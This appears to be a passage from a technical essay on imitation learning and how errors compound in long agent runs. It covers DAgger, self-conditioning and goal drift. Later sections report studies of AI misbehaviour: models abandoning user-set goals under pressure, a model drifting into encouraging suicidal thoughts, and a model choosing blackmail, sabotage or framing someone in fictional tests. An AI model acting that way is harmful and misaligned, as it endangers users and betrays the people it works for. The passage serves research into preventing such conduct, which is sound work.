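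The lower bound depends on several assumptions. The learner cannot recover from mistakes in the hard environments, so DAgger's linear bound does not apply there. The correct action in a state can also change from step to step, so a longer task gives the learner more correct actions to learn. Finally, the learner does not know how its actions change the state. A driver who has left the road can plan a way back only if she knows how the car responds to the wheel. A learner with this kind of knowledge, for instance from an accurate simulator, can reduce the loss to the order of |*S*|*T*^(3/2)/*N*, so doubling the task's length multiplies the loss by about 2.8 instead of 4.

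Some of the advantage of adversarial inverse reinforcement learning on long tasks may come from letting the learner practise in the environment rather than from inferring a reward. Rajaraman and colleagues treat such methods as approximations to the case where the learner knows the environment's dynamics. Assuming that the demonstrator pursues a goal well can also help, but in the worst case only when the learner knows the dynamics. In one family of environments where other learners' error must grow as *T*^(3/2), this assumption reduces the growth to linear.

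### Counting whole runs instead of single steps

In Foster and colleagues' analysis, behaviour cloning avoids quadratic growth under conditions that look closer to modern practice. They consider training with log loss, which is the behaviour-cloning objective used for language models. They assume that the demonstrator is deterministic and that the set of policies available to the learner, written Π, includes the demonstrator's own. With *n* demonstrations, the following bound holds with probability at least 1 − δ:

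$$J(\pi^*) - J(\hat\pi) \le \frac{8R\,\log(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}$$

Here $J(\pi^*)$ and $J(\hat\pi)$ are the expected total rewards of the demonstrator and the clone, |Π| is the number of available policies, and *R* is the largest total reward that a run can earn. The horizon *T* does not appear in the bound. If the only reward is one point for a correct set of accounts at the end, *R* is 1 and the bound is the same for a task of any length. If every step can earn a point, *R* equals *T* and the bound grows linearly with *T*.

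For example, suppose the learner chooses among a million policies, has 10,000 demonstrations and needs 95% confidence. With *R* equal to 1, the bound is 0.014. If the learner instead chose a separate policy from a million options for each of 100 steps, log|Π| would be 100 times as large and the bound would exceed 1, the largest possible loss. The result therefore relies on parameter sharing, meaning that the same parameters choose the action at every step, as they do in transformers.

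The proof treats each run as a whole. If the bookkeeper and the assistant start from the same situation, they stay in the same situation until they first disagree, so the chance that they ever disagree is the same whichever of them is in control. Her recordings therefore provide direct evidence about the assistant's own runs. The assistant loses nothing if the two never disagree, and at most *R* if they do. Log loss suits this argument because the log-probabilities of single actions add up to the log-probability of reproducing the whole run.

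The result is compatible with Ross and Bagnell's formula, which treats ε, the error rate per step, as fixed. Longer demonstrations contain more examples, and when steps share parameters, all of these examples help train the same policy, so ε can fall as tasks get longer. If the chance of a mistake somewhere in the run stays the same as the task doubles from 100 to 200 steps, ε falls from 0.001 to about 0.0005. An assistant that never recovers then spends an average of 9.7 of the 200 steps off track, about twice the 4.9 for the 100-step task. With ε still at 0.001, it would spend nearly four times as many steps off track as in the 100-step task.

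Foster and colleagues also show that DAgger cannot improve on this linear rate in general, even when every mistake is easy to recover from. It can still help in particular cases. One of their examples is a two-step task in which the demonstrator's first action follows a complicated random pattern, but the right response to any first action is simple. A clone has to learn the pattern, whereas DAgger can get the first action wrong and learn to correct it at the second step.

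### Whether the assumptions hold

The condition that Π contains the demonstrator's policy is hard to meet. Suppose the bookkeeper holds back an invoice because of a phone call that is not in the assistant's records. No policy that sees only the records can copy her reliably, however many months of work the engineers record. If even the best available policy errs in a fixed fraction of situations, the loss can again be of the order of that fraction times *RT*, which is quadratic in *T* when every step earns a reward. Foster and colleagues give a bound without the extra factor of *T* for such cases, but it depends on the mismatch over whole runs, which may itself grow as runs get longer.

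Training may also stop short of the best fit. When training minimises the number of mistakes on the recordings, a small shortfall can bring back the extra factor of *T*. Log loss is less fragile, because a small shortfall in its total over each run adds only a proportionate amount to the loss in performance.

Foster and colleagues trained neural networks to imitate other neural networks in four tasks, including making a simulated two-legged figure walk and playing the Atari game *BeamRider*. In these two, they varied the horizon from 50 to 500 steps and scaled the rewards so that the demonstrator always averaged about 1. The clones' loss hardly changed with the horizon, and in *BeamRider* it fell slightly. Foster and colleagues suggest that this is because longer demonstrations contain more data.

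The other two tasks gave less clear results. In a driving game with obstacles, the loss rose slightly with the horizon. It rose more in a task where a small transformer completed sequences of brackets, closing each one in the right order. Foster and colleagues attribute the increase to longer sequences needing a more complex policy. The demonstrator networks did have larger weights at longer horizons, which fits this explanation, although weight size is only a rough measure of complexity.

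In every task, the clone had the same network design as its demonstrator, so a perfect copy was always possible. The experiments therefore support the theory when its assumptions hold, but we can't learn from them how often a human demonstrator would satisfy those assumptions.

### Demonstrators who vary their choices

People do not always make the same choice in the same situation, and language models usually sample their responses at random. For a demonstrator of this kind, Foster and colleagues' bound is, up to constants and the confidence term,

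$$\sqrt{\frac{\sigma^2 \log|\Pi|}{n}} + \frac{R\,\log n\,\log|\Pi|}{n}$$

where σ² measures how much the demonstrator's random choices affect the reward she can expect. If the bookkeeper sometimes posts invoices by date and sometimes by supplier, and the order makes no difference, these choices add nothing to σ². If she sometimes checks a bank statement first and this saves hours of work later, they add a lot.

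The square root appears because the clone now has to estimate how often the demonstrator takes each action in a situation, which requires many recordings. A single recording can show what a deterministic demonstrator does. Halving the error therefore requires about four times as much data, compared with twice as much for a deterministic demonstrator.

In the worst case with a reward at every step, σ² is of the order of *T*², and the number of demonstrations needed for a fixed total loss grows with the square of the horizon *T*, even if the learner can ask the demonstrator questions. The number grows only linearly if no single choice, good or bad, changes the expected outcome by more than a fixed amount. This condition resembles recoverability, but it also limits how much better than usual an action can be.

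### When actions are continuous

The argument about whole runs works only if the clone can match the demonstrator's actions exactly. A language model can do this because it chooses each token from a finite list. A robot's joint can turn by any amount, so the clone may come within a hundredth of a degree but will practically never match exactly. So it disagrees with the demonstrator in practically every run, and the argument's bound provides no useful limit on the loss. Engineers instead need to know whether a tiny deviation shrinks or grows as the run continues.

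Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) prove in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* that a clone can make deviations grow exponentially even in a system that is stable both when left alone and when the demonstrator controls it. In a stable system, the effect of any disturbance dies away exponentially.

The proof uses a pair of simple systems. Two numbers describe each system's state, drift (*x*) and tilt (*y*). For one choice of the parameter, the next drift without any control is 1.5*x* + 0.75*y* in system A and −0.875*x* + 0.75*y* in system B. In A, drift also changes the tilt, which pulls the drift back. Both systems settle down without control.

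In the demonstrations the drift is always zero. The demonstrator's control signal for drift, added to the next value of *x*, is −0.75*y*, which cancels the effect of tilt and looks identical in both systems. The clone learns this correctly. But the recordings contain no information about how to respond to drift, so the clone has to choose a response *ax* for some number *a*. Since it now cancels the effect of tilt, which was what kept drift under control in A, the next drift is

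$$x' = (1.5 + a)\,x \ \text{ in A}, \qquad x' = (-0.875 + a)\,x \ \text{ in B}$$

Drift shrinks in A only if *a* is between −2.5 and −0.5, and in B only if *a* is between −0.125 and 1.875. These ranges do not overlap, so no value of *a* the clone could use makes drift shrink in both systems. With the best compromise, drift in at least one of them grows by about 19% per step, and a drift of 0.001 reaches almost 1 after 40 steps.

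The full construction adds a part of the task that the clone cannot learn perfectly, which produces the first small drift. Simchowitz and colleagues show that the error in use can then exceed the best achievable training error by a factor of the order of 1.05^*T*, up to a ceiling, which is about 130 for 100 steps and 17,000 for 200 before the ceiling applies. The result covers policies that respond smoothly to the current state, have no memory and add the same kind of random noise everywhere. If the system is unstable when left alone and has enough dimensions, the factor can reach 2^*T* for any policy, again up to a ceiling.

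The problem is missing information, so using the same recordings differently does not solve it. The theorems also cover inverse reinforcement learning when the learner cannot practise in the environment. They hold even if the learner already knows the true cost function, because the learner still cannot work out from it which system it is in.

In simulations of the stable construction, the clone's error when controlling the system rose during training, while its error on held-out recordings fell. Random control signals eventually did better than every learned policy because they left the system's natural stability intact. But Simchowitz and colleagues designed these systems as worst cases. In Foster and colleagues' experiments with a walking figure, which also had continuous actions, the clones did not get noticeably worse over 500 steps.

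### Action chunking and deliberate noise

Two common practices in robotics can prevent this exponential growth. Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025), in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*, explain when each works.

With action chunking, the policy observes the state, plans several actions and carries them all out before observing again. This prevents it from reacting badly to a small deviation at every step. In system A, if the controls do not react to a deviation of 1, it grows to about 1.7 and then dies away. After ten steps, the total deviation is smaller than it was at the start. The chunk therefore has to be long enough for the system's own stability to take effect.

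Zhang and colleagues prove that, with long enough chunks in a system that is stable without feedback, a policy's total squared error in use is at most a fixed multiple, independent of *T*, of its total squared error on the demonstrations. The guarantee requires the robot to carry out the chunk, so it does not cover a robot that plans ten actions but looks again after the first. In a simulated task in which a robot hangs up a tool, carrying out slightly longer chunks greatly increased the success rate. Robots often meet the stability condition because a low-level controller steers the arm towards whatever position the policy outputs. Longer chunks also delay the response to unexpected events, so engineers have reason to keep them short.

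Chunking is not enough if the system is unstable without feedback. For such systems, Zhang and colleagues analyse adding small random disturbances to some of the demonstrator's actions while recording the actions she intended. The recordings then show how she responds to small deviations. In the example above, a little drift would reveal the right value of *a*. The engineers also keep some undisturbed recordings, because a clone trained only on disturbed runs can learn a slightly wrong path.

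Unlike DAgger, this method collects all the data before training and doesn't require the demonstrator to review the clone's work. On a simulated running robot, large enough disturbances worked about as well as methods that collect new data in each round. On a simulated humanoid, those methods sometimes did worse, partly because a poor early policy leads to situations that aren't useful to label. Simchowitz and colleagues had already shown that natural variety in the demonstrations can have a similar effect, since ordinary cloning avoids exponential growth in error if the demonstrations spread widely enough around the usual path.

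The idea could apply to office work, though the theorem does not cover that case. Engineers could put a few misposted invoices into a copy of the accounts and record how the bookkeeper finds and corrects them.

### Copying the wrong cue

A clone can also have a low error rate on the recordings because it relies on something that accompanies the right action without causing it. Pim de Haan, Dinesh Jayaraman and Sergey Levine called this causal confusion in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (2019). Their example is a car with a dashboard light that comes on whenever the driver brakes. A clone that sees the light may learn to brake when the light is on, instead of when a pedestrian is ahead. When the clone drives, the light stays off until the clone brakes, so it may never brake. Hiding the light from the clone could improve its driving, even though the clone would have less information.

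A low error rate on a recording can hide the problem almost completely. Suppose a recording lasts 100 steps and the driver brakes once, for ten steps in a row. A clone that repeats the driver's previous action is wrong only when the braking starts and when it ends, so it is 98% accurate on the recording. But when the clone drives, it repeats its own previous action, so if it starts out moving, it will never brake.

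If the clone can see both the pedestrian and the light, recordings in which the light is off despite a pedestrian, or on without one, will be evidence against using the light as the cue to brake. If the recordings contain no such cases, DAgger can create them. When the clone drives towards a pedestrian with the light off, the demonstrator marks that she would brake. De Haan and colleagues likewise proposed identifying which cues matter by asking the demonstrator or trying out policies in the environment.

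Foster and colleagues list causal confusion among the instabilities that probably occur in practice but that existing theory is too coarse to explain.

### Which assumptions decide the rate

The table gives the growth in total loss for a fixed number of demonstrations, with each step worth up to one point.

| Conditions | Growth with the horizon |
|---|---|
| Fixed error rate per step and no recovery | Quadratic, until the whole task is lost |
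| Fixed error rate on the learner's own states, and recoverable mistakes | Linear |
| Finite actions, deterministic demonstrator, log loss, shared parameters, and a policy class that contains the demonstrator | Linear |
| The same, but with a separate policy for each step | Quadratic in the worst case, or linear with DAgger if mistakes are recoverable |
| The same, with shared parameters but a demonstrator who varies her choices | Linear, but keeping the loss fixed may take quadratically more demonstrations |
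| Continuous actions, a smooth policy without memory, and dynamics the recordings do not reveal | Exponential in the worst case, up to a ceiling |

The exponential results are the least directly relevant to an assistant that works through text and software tools, because its actions are discrete. The assistant also uses the same parameters at every step, so whether its losses grow linearly or quadratically depends mainly on whether it has the information to copy the demonstrator accurately and, if not, whether it can recover from its remaining mistakes. Engineers can test recovery by starting the assistant in off-track states and measuring how often it gets back on track.

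Compounding matters less when one action can do most of the damage. If an assistant has a 0.1% chance at each step, independent of other steps, of making an irreversible payment to the wrong person, the chance that it does so at least once is 9.5% in 100 steps and 63% in 1,000. That chance grows at most in proportion to the number of steps, and learning to recover afterwards does not reduce it.

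## Whether language models drift off course in long interactions

A language model generates each token from all the text before it, including its own output, so an early error becomes part of the text it continues. In the worst case, the resulting loss grows with the square of the task's length. The log-loss result allows much slower growth, but its conditions are hard to check for a large model, so experiments are needed to measure how far real models drift.

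### LeCun's argument

In slides for a debate at New York University in March 2023, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, argued that models which write one token at a time are "doomed". Let *e* be the probability that any one token takes the answer outside the set of correct answers. The probability that an answer of *n* tokens is correct is then

$$P(\text{correct}) = (1-e)^n$$

The bookkeeping assistant that never recovers has the same chance of having made no errors after *n* steps. If *e* is 0.001, fewer than 1% of 5,000-token answers are correct.

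The formula assumes that the error rate *e* is constant, that errors are independent, and that the model never corrects one. Whether the last assumption is reasonable depends on what counts as an error. If *e* covers every slip, the formula leaves out the model's ability to notice a wrong total and fix it on the next line. If *e* covers only tokens after which no correct answer is possible, the last assumption holds by definition, but *e* may be extremely small, because few slips are unrecoverable while the model can still revise its answer. LeCun's conclusion requires a substantial rate of unrecoverable errors, which the formula doesn't establish.

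The error rate is also unlikely to be the same for every token. Shen, Qin and colleagues (2026) point out in *Supervised Fine-Tuning Needs to Unlock the Potential of Token Priority* that common phrases and grammatical filler vastly outnumber the words that decide an answer's meaning. An answer can therefore be twice as long without containing twice as many chances to go wrong.

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, accept LeCun's assumptions for the sake of argument and draw a more hopeful conclusion from them. They calculate the longest task that a model can complete with probability *s*:

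$$H_s = \frac{\ln s}{\ln(1-e)}$$

For a success rate of one half, this gives 69 steps at an error rate of 1%, 693 at 0.1% and 6,931 at 0.01%. Halving a small error rate roughly doubles the length of task a model can handle, even though its accuracy on a single step hardly changes. Sinha and colleagues connect this to a finding by METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, that the length of software task the best models complete half the time had been doubling about every seven months. METR's January 2026 update put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days. According to this reply, LeCun's formula describes a model with a fixed error rate but doesn't limit how long a task later models can handle.

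Foster and colleagues' theory suggests another reply, that if the demonstrations are as long as the tasks, *e* need not stay fixed as *n* grows.

### How one mistake can lead to others

LeCun's formula treats errors as independent. If one error makes later errors more likely, matters could be worse than the formula implies. This might happen because supervised fine-tuning gives the model no practice at recovering from its own mistakes. During training, the model predicts each token from the demonstrator's earlier tokens, not its own. Suppose the assistant would have entered the wrong account number. Training lowers the probability of that number, then has the assistant predict the next token as if it had entered the right one. In use, the assistant has to continue from whatever it wrote. Researchers call this mismatch exposure bias, and Shen and colleagues argue that it teaches a model to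 treat everything before the current token as correct.

They argue for this in their paper but do not measure it. Pretraining text also contains plenty of mistakes that somebody later corrects, for example in forum threads and published errata, so a language model is trained on more examples of recovery than a robot that learns only from flawless recordings.

The other possible cause is that the model draws the wrong conclusion from its own actions. The bookkeeper in the earlier example holds back an invoice because of a phone call that the records omit. In her recordings, a held invoice is good evidence that somebody phoned, and a model trained on them will learn this. When the model itself holds an invoice, perhaps by chance, it may make the same inference and act as if there had been a call. It might then tell the supplier that the invoice is in dispute.

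Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021), in *Shaking the foundations*, call this a self-delusion. In their simplest example, one box contains a prize and another a frog. An expert knows where the prize is and always opens that box. A model that learns from her choices but can't see what she knows picks each box half the time. It then predicts with certainty that the box it picked holds the prize, because in its data the chosen box always did.

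In general, let θ be the hidden fact, *a* the action and *o* what happens next. A model that treats its own action like the expert's updates its beliefs as on the left, when it should do so as on the right:

$$P(\theta \mid a, o) \propto P(\theta)\,P(a \mid \theta)\,P(o \mid \theta, a) \qquad\quad P(\theta \mid \mathrm{do}(a), o) \propto P(\theta)\,P(o \mid \theta, a)$$

The notation do(*a*) marks an action that the model chose without knowing θ. The extra factor on the left, $P(a \mid \theta)$, is evidence about θ when the expert acts, because her choice depends on θ. The factor should drop out for the model's own actions, which don't depend on θ.

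A second example shows how the error can persist despite contrary evidence. A gambling machine has five arms. The best one pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The expert picks the best arm with probability 0.6 and each of the others with probability 0.1. Suppose the model imitating her pulls arm 3 and wins nothing. The loss should cut the odds that arm 3 is the best, relative to any other arm, to a third of what they were. But the model also treats its own choice as if the expert had made it, which multiplies those odds by six. Overall the odds double, so the model grows more confident in arm 3 each time it pulls that arm and loses.

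Ortega and colleagues simulated three runs of twenty rounds. When the model treated its own actions as evidence, it settled on a wrong arm in two of the runs. When it did not, it was mostly choosing the best arm by the end of every run.

Exposure bias matters less as the copy becomes more accurate, but Ortega and colleagues show that when the expert acted on information hidden from the model, self-delusion remains however much data the model has. Recordings of the expert are not enough in general to fix this, so their remedy resembles DAgger. They conclude that "imitation requires knowing the reasons behind actions", where the reasons are the facts the expert acted on. The problem becomes negligible when the model can see those facts or work them out, so a detailed prompt should help.

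The hidden fact can also be what kind of agent is writing. Suppose that 99% of the bookkeepers in the training data are careful and make mistakes on 1% of entries, while the rest are careless and make mistakes on 20%. A model should predict an error rate of about 1.2% for a new bookkeeper, rising to about 4% after one mistake and 16% after a second. These predictions are sensible for somebody else's entries, but a model that uses them to choose its own next entry becomes more error-prone with each mistake it makes.

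### Keeping a running total

Sinha and colleagues tested whether language models drift off course over long interactions, using a task so simple that a long run mostly measures whether the model can keep doing it correctly. The prompt contains a dictionary that pairs 100 common five-letter words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. At each turn the user names a word, and the model adds its number to a running total. A turn counts as correct if the model adds the right amount to its previous total, even if that total was already wrong.

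Seven models of 4 to 32 billion parameters first answered directly, without writing out their reasoning. All but the two smallest were almost perfect on the first turn. Yet even the best, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs within 15 turns. A model with a constant error rate of 1% per turn would have taken 69 turns to reach that point. The tested models' error rate per turn also rose as the runs went on.

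Sinha and colleagues tested whether models become less accurate in long conversations because of the length itself or because of earlier errors. They replaced the model's earlier answers with answers that contained a chosen share of errors. When the whole history was correct, very large models such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 were still almost perfect at turn 100, so length alone had little effect on their accuracy. As the share of errors in the history rose, accuracy at turn 100 fell in both small and very large models, an effect Sinha and colleagues call self-conditioning.

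The model may be using its earlier answers as evidence of how accurate the next one should be. This explains the result better than a lack of practice at recovering from mistakes, because adding 12 to a wrong total is no harder than adding it to a right one.

In this test, the effect did not appear in the thinking versions of Qwen3, which are trained with reinforcement learning to reason before answering. They were just as accurate at turn 100 when every earlier answer in the history was wrong. Sinha and colleagues also prompted ordinary models to reason step by step, but the effect remained, so writing out the reasoning is not enough by itself to prevent it.

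Sinha and colleagues offer two explanations. Reinforcement learning may train a model to produce the right answer instead of the most likely continuation. Alternatively, the thinking models may be safe because the software deletes their earlier reasoning from the conversation, which makes them more likely to treat each turn afresh. The thinking models' reasoning did not refer back to their earlier answers, and ordinary models also improved when the researchers removed old turns from view. Deleting history works here only because the latest total contains everything the model needs. An agent corresponding with a supplier would have problems if it forgot last week's messages.

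Telling the Gemma 3 models to check their previous total before continuing helped at first, but the checks soon filled the context window. The Qwen3 thinking models, given the same instruction, sometimes made new mistakes while checking.

Reasoning also greatly increased how much a model could do in one turn. Without it, no model could reliably add more than about six numbers. With it, GPT-5 could add 2,176 numbers and Claude 4 Sonnet 432, getting the total right at least 80% of the time. By LeCun's formula, GPT-5's result implies an error rate of about one in 10,000 per number, and a lower rate per token, since each number takes several tokens to process. These were the leading models of mid-2025.

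The evidence that self-conditioning affects agents doing more realistic work is weaker. Sinha and colleagues read annotated failures from three agent benchmarks and estimate that the agent kept repeating an earlier mistake in about 20% of failures on GAIA (research questions), 33% on WebShop (a simulated online shop) and 48% on ALFWorld (household tasks in text). But an agent may also repeat a mistake because it can't find another approach, and reading a transcript can't rule this out.

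### Teacher corrections for language-model agents

If recordings lack examples of recovery, DAgger should help language-model agents as it helped game-playing agents. Li, Qiang and colleagues (2026) tested it on software engineering in *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents*. They used Qwen3-Coder-30B as the teacher for two smaller student models, with 4 and 8 billion parameters.

At each turn, a random draw decides whether the teacher or the student acts, and the teacher's share of turns falls towards zero during training. As in the original method, the teacher labels every situation that comes up, whoever is acting.

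The table gives the share of problems each model solved on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real bug reports from open-source projects. The researchers used 466 of its 500 problems because the others would not run on their system.

| Training | 4B student | 8B student |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.2% | 7.7% |
| Reinforcement learning | 11.6% | 8.2% |
| Supervised fine-tuning on the teacher's successful runs | 22.9% | 23.4% |
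| On-policy distillation | 23.4% | 26.2% |
| Student starts each task, teacher finishes it | 24.5% | 27.3% |
| DAgger | 27.3% | 29.8% |

In on-policy distillation, the student takes every action and the teacher rates each token it writes. DAgger scored higher than this method, the strongest alternative, by 3.9 points with the smaller student and 3.6 with the larger one. Chance can easily shift a score on 466 problems by two points, so either gain could be partly luck, but DAgger also scored highest with both students on a separate set of 100 problems. The comparison with reinforcement learning is less fair, because that method trained on only 293 tasks while the others had over 2,000. OpenAI reported in February 2026 that many of the benchmark's harder problems have faulty tests, which affects the absolute scores more than the differences between methods.

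Ordinary fine-tuning largely taught the model to submit solutions. The 4B model submitted one for only 52% of the problems before fine-tuning and 98% after. DAgger did not raise that share further, so its advantage over ordinary fine-tuning came from better solutions.

The researchers also measured distribution shift directly. They let the 4B student work on 100 tasks alone and used the KL divergence to calculate how far its choices differed from the teacher's in the situations it reached. With supervised fine-tuning, the divergence fell from about 0.27 to 0.10, then rose to 0.126 as training continued. With DAgger, it fell to about 0.10 and stayed there. The rise would be expected if a student trained only on the teacher's runs had no guidance in its own. However, overfitting to the training data might also make a student diverge from the teacher everywhere, and the measurement can't rule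 this out because it covered only situations that the student reached.

A teacher's advice can also become less reliable once the student is off track. *SOD* (Zhong, Zheng et al., 2026) studied small models that solve problems with tools such as a code interpreter. A model that reasons in text alone drifts away from its teacher gradually, but a wrong tool call suddenly puts a false result into the conversation. After such errors, the gap between student and teacher widened faster and faster. The teacher's predictions also became more uncertain, since it would rarely have got into such a situation itself. Giving the teacher's ratings less weight at steps where the two models diverged raised a 1.7-billion-parameter student's average score on four benchmarks from 36.3% to 43.0%.

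Engineers can check the teacher's corrections where the task provides a test. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *LLM4Cov*, trained a student model to write programs that test computer-chip designs. They took the worst of several drafts by the student, asked the teacher to revise it, and kept the revision only if a simulator showed that it tested more of the design. Later in training they also used the student's own successful repairs. The student reached a pass rate of 69.2%, about five points above its teacher's. A simulator can't measure whether an agent handled a dishonest request well, so this check is harder to apply to values.

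### What reinforcement learning changes

Developers also train current agents by reinforcement learning, in which the model acts in situations it has created and so practises recovering from its mistakes, as it does not in ordinary fine-tuning. This makes today's agents poor test cases for the theory of imitation. If an agent stays on course for hours, that does not show that behaviour cloning alone would have kept it there, and an agent that goes wrong may be pursuing a badly chosen reward rather than accumulating imitation errors.

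In *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) compared fine-tuning with reinforcement learning on tasks where the model updates a data structure, such as by inserting and deleting items in a list. They trained the models on small problems and tested them on larger ones. The fine-tuned model did well on problems like those in its training data, but its accuracy dropped sharply on longer ones. The model trained by reinforcement learning held up better.

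However, a model rewarded only for single operations improved at those but gained little on sequences of them. A model rewarded for completing whole sequences improved at sequences without falling behind on single operations. The improvement on sequences seems to come from practising long runs, in which the model has to build on its own earlier results. A developer who rewards an agent only for short tasks may therefore see little improvement on long ones.

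### Goal drift

An agent can perform every step competently and still stop pursuing the goal its user set. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report: Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, measured this in a simulated investment firm. The agent manages a portfolio, and its instructions set a goal, such as minimising the carbon emissions of the companies it invests in. Over 30 simulated quarters, it receives emails from dissatisfied stakeholders and news of competitors doing well by maximising profit. None of these messages tells it to change its goal. Once it starts to drift from its goal, it also sees articles that praise its new direction.

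The drift score compares how the agent spends its budget with and without this pressure. If it puts 80% of its budget into low-emission companies without the pressure and 60% with it, it scores 0.2. The researchers averaged the scores over 20 runs for each of four models: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini.

When the instructions simply stated the goal, every model drifted. Drift scores ranged from 0.25 to 0.37 when the goal was to cut emissions and the pressure favoured profit, and from 0.51 to 0.93 when the goal was profit and the pressure favoured cutting emissions, so the models abandoned the profit goal more readily. Telling the agent that this was its "one and only goal" and that it should ignore the other one reduced drift significantly in every case. With this instruction, the best agent, built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, kept almost perfectly to its goal for more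 than 100,000 tokens.

Some of the drift under the plainer instructions may have been reasonable, since a human manager whose stakeholders kept asking for a change of direction might well conclude that the firm's goal had changed. The firmer instructions removed that ambiguity, which may explain part of their effect. In either case, the agent drifted because of the messages it received, not because of its own mistakes.

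Another version of the experiment included no such messages. The agent was instructed to pursue profit first, to raise money, and then to switch to cutting emissions and sell its high-emission shares. Agents drifted more from their final goal when the profit phase had lasted longer. Buying profitable shares had been correct during that phase, so the agents seem to have continued a pattern in their own past behaviour that contained no errors. Arike and colleagues found that drift was correlated with a growing tendency to match patterns as the context got longer.

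Training a model to predict text rewards it for continuing patterns, so imitation is a plausible source of this behaviour. But the developers also trained these models on human preferences, and a model that has learned to please people might give in to an unhappy stakeholder for that reason. The experiment can't separate the two influences.

### Persona drift

Long conversations can also change the character a model seems to be playing. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) tracked this change inside three open models, Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. They used what they call the Assistant Axis, a direction in a model's internal activity that reflects how much it behaves like the Assistant. They found this direction by comparing each model's average activity when it answered questions normally with its average when it played up to 275 characters, including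 a consultant, a jester and a ghost.

Other language models then played users in conversations of up to 15 turns, with 100 conversations on each of four subjects. The tested models stayed close to their usual character when helping with coding and writing, but moved well away from it when the user was working through emotional problems or pressing them about the nature of AI. This happened with all three tested models, whichever of three systems played the user. None of the simulated users was trying to make the model misbehave.

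Users' messages seem to cause most of this movement. The content of the latest user message accounted for 53% to 77% of the variation in where the next reply fell on the axis, but only about 10% of the variation in how far that reply had moved from the previous one. If the model's own earlier replies were mainly causing the drift, the latest message should have predicted the next reply's position less well. The model's replies may still contribute, because a user's message partly responds to what the model just wrote. For example, a model that answers a distressed user in an intense, poetic style may prompt a more intense message in return.

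Distance from the usual character is also associated with harmful behaviour. The researchers asked Qwen to play a role, had it answer an unrelated question, and then made a harmful request. The further its first reply lay from the Assistant end, the more often it complied with the request, with correlations of 0.39 to 0.52 across the models tested. The role also mattered, since the model was more likely to help with harmful requests as a demon than as an angel, though both roles lie about equally far from the Assistant.

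To limit drift, Lu and colleagues adjust the model's internal activity as it writes. If *h* is the activity at one layer, *v* the direction of the axis and τ a minimum position on it, they replace *h* with

$$h - v \cdot \min(\langle h, v\rangle - \tau,\ 0)$$

where ⟨*h*, *v*⟩ is the current position. If τ is 10 and the position has fallen to 4, this adds 6 in the direction of the Assistant. If the position is already above 10, nothing changes. They set τ near the usual position of the model's ordinary replies and apply the rule at several neighbouring layers.

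When prompts told Qwen and Llama to play a harmful character, this adjustment cut harmful responses by nearly 60% without lowering scores on tests of knowledge, mathematics, instruction-following and emotional intelligence. For drift over a long conversation, the evidence consists of individual cases. In one, Llama gradually lost its usual character while talking to a simulated user in distress and ended up encouraging suicidal thoughts. The adjustment made its responses less harmful.

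The adjustment keeps a model near its trained character but doesn't improve that character. Lu and colleagues conclude that current training "only loosely tethers" models to the Assistant, and call for training methods that anchor models to it more deeply.

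## Experiments comparing training on actions with training on reasons and values

Developers might anchor a model's character more deeply by changing what its training examples contain. Kutasov and colleagues compared examples in which an AI agent does the right thing with examples in which it also explains why. They trained Claude Sonnet 4 further and measured how often it acted harmfully in three kinds of fictional test, which gave it an opportunity to blackmail somebody, sabotage research or frame somebody for a crime. Before the extra training, it took the opportunity 22% of the time on average.

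### The same choice, with and without reasons

The researchers first tried training the model on situations like those in the tests. Claude wrote tens of thousands of scenarios in which an assistant has a strong goal and an unethical way to achieve it, such as sabotaging a competing AI's work. The researchers collected responses and had a language model remove any in which the assistant took the unethical option. Fine-tuning on about 10,000 of the remaining transcripts reduced harmful behaviour only from 22% to 15%.

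They then produced new responses with an extra instruction in the prompt. The most effective version told the model to think carefully about the role of AI agents, admit uncertainty, work transparently within society's rules and leave final decisions to humans. In the new responses, the assistant still resisted the temptation but paid more attention to its ethical obligations. They removed the instruction before training, so the model learned only from the responses. This training reduced harmful behaviour to about 3%.

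Two published excerpts illustrate the difference. In the one written without the instruction, an assistant that assesses damage to fishing boats declines to sabotage a rival system. It mostly discusses the boats' safety and adds briefly that sabotage would compromise its integrity. In the one written with the instruction, an assistant refuses to alter performance data because that would falsify records. It plans to say openly that the measure is unfair and to object through proper channels.

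| Training data | Tokens | Harmful behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training | – | 22% |
| Test-like scenarios, filtered for the right action | 30 million | 15% |
| Test-like scenarios, with responses that also discuss ethics | about 29 million | about 3% |
| The same, with more data | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users facing dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

Reasons may not account for the whole difference between 15% and 3%, because the first dataset could not teach the model much. Its responses were ones the model already tended to give. If a model behaves well with probability *p*, keeping only its good responses changes the distribution of its responses by a KL divergence of

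$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_{\text{good}} \,\|\, \pi) = \log\frac{1}{p}$$

If *p* is 0.78, this comes to 0.25 per transcript, whatever its length. The model could learn as much from a single token that it already gave a probability of 78%. Responses written under a new instruction can differ from the model's usual ones in every sentence, so the model can learn much more from them.

The instruction also changed more than the reasoning. An assistant told to defer to humans may choose different next steps and write in a different tone, and the model could pick up those habits too. A cleaner test would be to delete the ethical reasoning from the responses that produced the 3% result and train on what was left. The amount of data does not explain the difference, since the researchers got similar results when they repeated some measurements with exactly 8,000 transcripts per dataset.

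The pressure in the training prompt also seems to matter. Training on well-behaved responses lowered the rate of harmful behaviour more when the prompt told the model to stop at nothing to achieve its goals. A model is less likely to behave well after such an instruction, so training on each good response has more bad behaviour to correct.

### Advice to people facing dilemmas

A model trained on scenarios that resemble the tests may learn to handle those scenarios and little else. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on such scenarios, and its blackmail rate fell almost to zero. But in situations far from its training data, it misbehaved much more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5.

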